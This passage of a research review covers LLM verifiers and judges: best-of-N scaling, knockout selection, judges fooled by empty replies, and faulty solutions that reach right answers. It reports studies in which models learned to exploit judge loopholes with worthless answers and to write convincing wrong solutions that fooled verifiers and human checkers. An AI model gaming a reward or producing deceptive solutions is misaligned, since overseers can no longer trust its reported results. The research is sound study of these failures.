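With 16 candidates, the best score in the pool is usually a high score, and 71% of candidates with a high score are correct. With 256 candidates, the pool contains a top score 92% of the time, and a candidate with a top score is no more likely to be correct than a random one. If wrong answers got top scores more often than right answers did, choosing from a large pool would do worse than taking a single sample.

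Cobbe and colleagues found that their verifier did worse with more than 400 candidate solutions per problem. They got better results by taking a vote among the answers of several top-ranked solutions, which limits the effect of any one misleading solution.

This can happen even if the verifier has no special flaw at high scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-N as a contest between the highest scores of correct and incorrect answers. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, accuracy can fall as N grows when the scores of incorrect answers are more spread out. Suppose correct answers average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. A correct answer is then about 3.3 times as likely as an incorrect one to score near 2, but an incorrect answer is about 17 times as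 likely as a correct one to score near 6. The paper also derives a test that uses only the scores, with no labels for which answers are correct, to estimate the risk of drawing too many samples.

Small experiments may not reveal that accuracy falls with more candidates. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *ROC-N-Reroll* that accuracy depends on the shape of the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the rate at which it accepts correct answers against the rate for wrong ones as the threshold changes. Results with little compute depend on a different part of the curve from results with a lot, so in general you can't predict the second from the first. In the worked example, accuracy rises until there are about 13 candidates, so tests with fewer would not show the later fall. Dorner and colleagues also found that, for the same compute, stopping at the first candidate above a threshold beats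 best-of-N.

The better rule depends on the verifier and the test. Iyengar tried choosing the candidate with the highest score from a system that combines many verifiers. On MATH-500, this was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for accepting or rejecting candidates with language-model judges. On GPQA, it was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single verdict per candidate.

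### Whether a knockout avoids the problem

If a pairwise judge in effect scores each solution separately and prefers the higher score, a knockout returns the highest-scoring candidate, just as direct scoring would. The knockout therefore doesn't protect against wrong answers that the judge scores highly.

A knockout helps against errors that vary from match to match. In direct scoring, one lucky score is enough for a wrong candidate to win. In a knockout of 64, it has to win six matches, and if it has an even chance in each, it has a 1 in 64 chance of winning the tournament. But a wrong answer that the judge consistently prefers still wins, as in the earlier example of a shared misconception.

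The evidence favours knockouts, but only for fairly small pools. In PairJudge RM's controlled test, the knockout became slightly more accurate as the pool grew from 16 to 64 candidates, while choosing the highest-scoring solution became less accurate. Some of the knockout's stability may come from grouping candidates by answer, as a vote does. The test also could not show a decline that starts only after several hundred candidates.

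### Training against a flawed verifier

Training against a verifier makes whatever the verifier accepts more common, whereas selection only chooses among answers the generator already writes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives an extreme example from five short training runs. On average, the verifier's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Before training, 56.2% of the accepted answers were already wrong, so training could reinforce wrong answers from the start.

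A more accurate verifier reduces the harm from wrongly accepted answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used verifiers to check answers to medical and scientific questions against a checklist. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of reference judges on 76% to 82% of items. When it supplied the reward, the scores it gave rose sharply, but the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel on 92% of items, the two scores rose together. Even then, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of the items the verifier newly credited on medical questions and 19% to 28% on scientific ones.

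The errors that get past a better verifier can also be harder for people to notice. In an older experiment from *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), one model learned to write convincing wrong solutions while a verifier learned to catch them. In early rounds, the solutions that fooled the verifier often contained several obvious mistakes. In later rounds, their flaws were subtler, and people checking them under time pressure labelled fewer of them correctly.

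### Repairing judges that accept empty replies

Generative judges have even accepted replies with no content as correct, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). To repair this, they took 160,000 ordinary judging examples, added 20,000 contentless replies labelled incorrect, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the result. They then tested it with contentless replies that weren't in the training data, on five sets of questions:

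| Judge | Contentless replies accepted, average | Worst case | Accuracy on a hard test of ordinary judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training as a judge | 12.6% | 31.0% | 80.2% |
| Ordinary examples only | 1.1% | 11.5% | 82.5% |
| Ordinary and contentless examples | 0.1% | 2.9% | 84.4% |

Ordinary training accounts for most of the average improvement, and the added examples mattered most in the worst cases. They didn't make the judge too strict. Its accuracy on an easier test of ordinary judging was 94.5% with the added examples and 95.0% without them.

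Having the judge reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average acceptance of contentless replies from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model, so it was not a reliable fix. Removing the question from the prompt worked very well in mathematics, where the larger model's acceptance rate on grade-school problems fell from 87.6% to zero, but on general reasoning questions the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. All these judges had a reference answer to compare with the reply, so the rates may differ for a verifier without one.

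### Predicting which flaw a model will exploit

A list of a judge's errors doesn't show which of them will matter in training, because a model can't earn a reward for an answer it never writes. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two rates into a measure they call exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers of this kind × share of them the judge accepts

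Suppose a model writes 256 answers per step. If 0.3% of them contain a flaw that the judge misses 90% of the time, the judge rewards about 0.7 of these wrong answers per step. If 4% contain a second flaw, which the judge misses only 30% of the time, it rewards about 3.1. The model should learn to produce the second flaw first, even though the judge is less likely to accept each answer that contains it.

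Lyu and colleagues tested this with 14 known kinds of worthless answer, seven judges and a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning mathematics. The model almost never wrote such answers by itself (19 times in about 175,000), so the researchers first fine-tuned it to write them at controlled rates. In 12 of the 36 main runs, it then exploited the judge. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, the highest judge error rate in six, and the highest rate of production by the model in two. In six further runs, the researchers planted only two kinds of answer, chosen so that exposure and one of the separate rates gave different predictions. The prediction based on exposure was correct in all six.

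A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to this risk. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the model's ordinary answers, but the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The judge it was built from was less accurate, at 93.3%, but the model exploited it in only one of three runs.

The model did not exploit the judge on easy problems. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers in its group, and on easy problems most of those answers earn a reward too. On hard problems, a worthless answer may be the only one the judge accepts. The advantage for such an answer was about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems.

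When the researchers blocked one flaw, the model often exploited another. In two runs where they blocked the flaw that had been exploited first, exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later. Exposure predicted which flaw the model would exploit first in three of the four runs with a blocked flaw. Exposure is less useful for predicting what happens afterwards, when a flaw that the judge accepts more often can take over. Measuring it also requires a list of flaws, and a larger model may find flaws that aren't on the list.

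Judges released in 2026 still differ widely on these tests. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted one kind of worthless answer on 84.7% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 kinds on at most 1.5%.

Training on false positives doesn't always do measurable harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models to write programs, using either the original tests (about three per problem) or about 105 additional tests per problem. In the main experiment, the original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points. But on new problems, the models trained with the additional tests scored only 0.2 points higher, and the data ruled out a gap much above 0.75 points.

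An audit confirmed bugs in about 48% of the rewarded programs that failed the additional tests. But the share of false positives didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. A bug that the tests for one problem miss probably won't be rewarded on most others, whereas an empty reply can be rewarded on many problems. Zhang could also sample from the untrained model to predict fairly well which problems would reward wrong programs. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so larger models or longer training might produce different results.

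### Right answers from faulty solutions

A solution can also reach the right answer by bad reasoning. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read step by step through solutions with correct final answers. They counted a solution as faulty if it skipped essential steps, misapplied a rule, made an unjustified assumption, miscalculated or misunderstood a concept. One solution assumed the values of a function at three points and still got the right answer.

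Drawing more candidates raised both the share of right answers and the share of sound solutions, but the gap between the two remained. Faulty solutions were more common on harder problems. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a general model, also produced them more often than a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, mainly because it skipped more steps and made more logical errors. These results are consistent with the earlier finding that over 90% of a sample of correct GSM8K answers had sound reasoning, because GSM8K consists of grade-school problems. The experiment didn't include newer models that reason at length.

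Right answers reached through unsound reasoning inflate pass@N most, because one lucky solution is enough for a problem to count as solved. When people checked the reasoning, the gap between pass@N and best-of-N was much smaller than when only final answers were checked. Part of the improvement that a perfect selector appears to offer therefore comes from these lucky solutions.

A verifier trained on final-answer labels learns to accept such solutions. The classification loss is lowest when the verifier scores each recognisable kind of solution by the share of that kind that reaches the right answer. If solutions that skip a certain step reach the right answer 70% of the time in the training data, the verifier should score them 0.7, whether or not the step was essential. This is the right target when only the final answer matters, but not for a proof or for a solution that will be used to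 train another model.

Cobbe and colleagues labeled solutions by their final answers, and acknowledged that this counted some flawed reasoning as correct. They also found that a small verifier worked well with a large generator, and suggested that verifiers may often rely on coarse cues instead of checking thoroughly. A verifier that predicted the outcome after every token eventually did better than one that predicted it only once, at the end. They think the repeated predictions encouraged the verifier to judge the reasoning throughout, although the labels still came from the final answer.

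Training a generative verifier on these labels can penalise good checking. If the verifier correctly finds a flaw in a solution with the right answer and rejects the solution, its verdict contradicts the label. A filter on verdicts discards that rationale, and reinforcement learning makes it less probable while rewarding rationales that miss the flaw. GenRM's second filter gives some protection by dropping a candidate unless most of its rationales agree with the label. This works only if the model that writes the rationales usually notices the flaw, and Wang and colleagues found that even GPT-4o was poor at spotting faulty steps in solutions with right answers.
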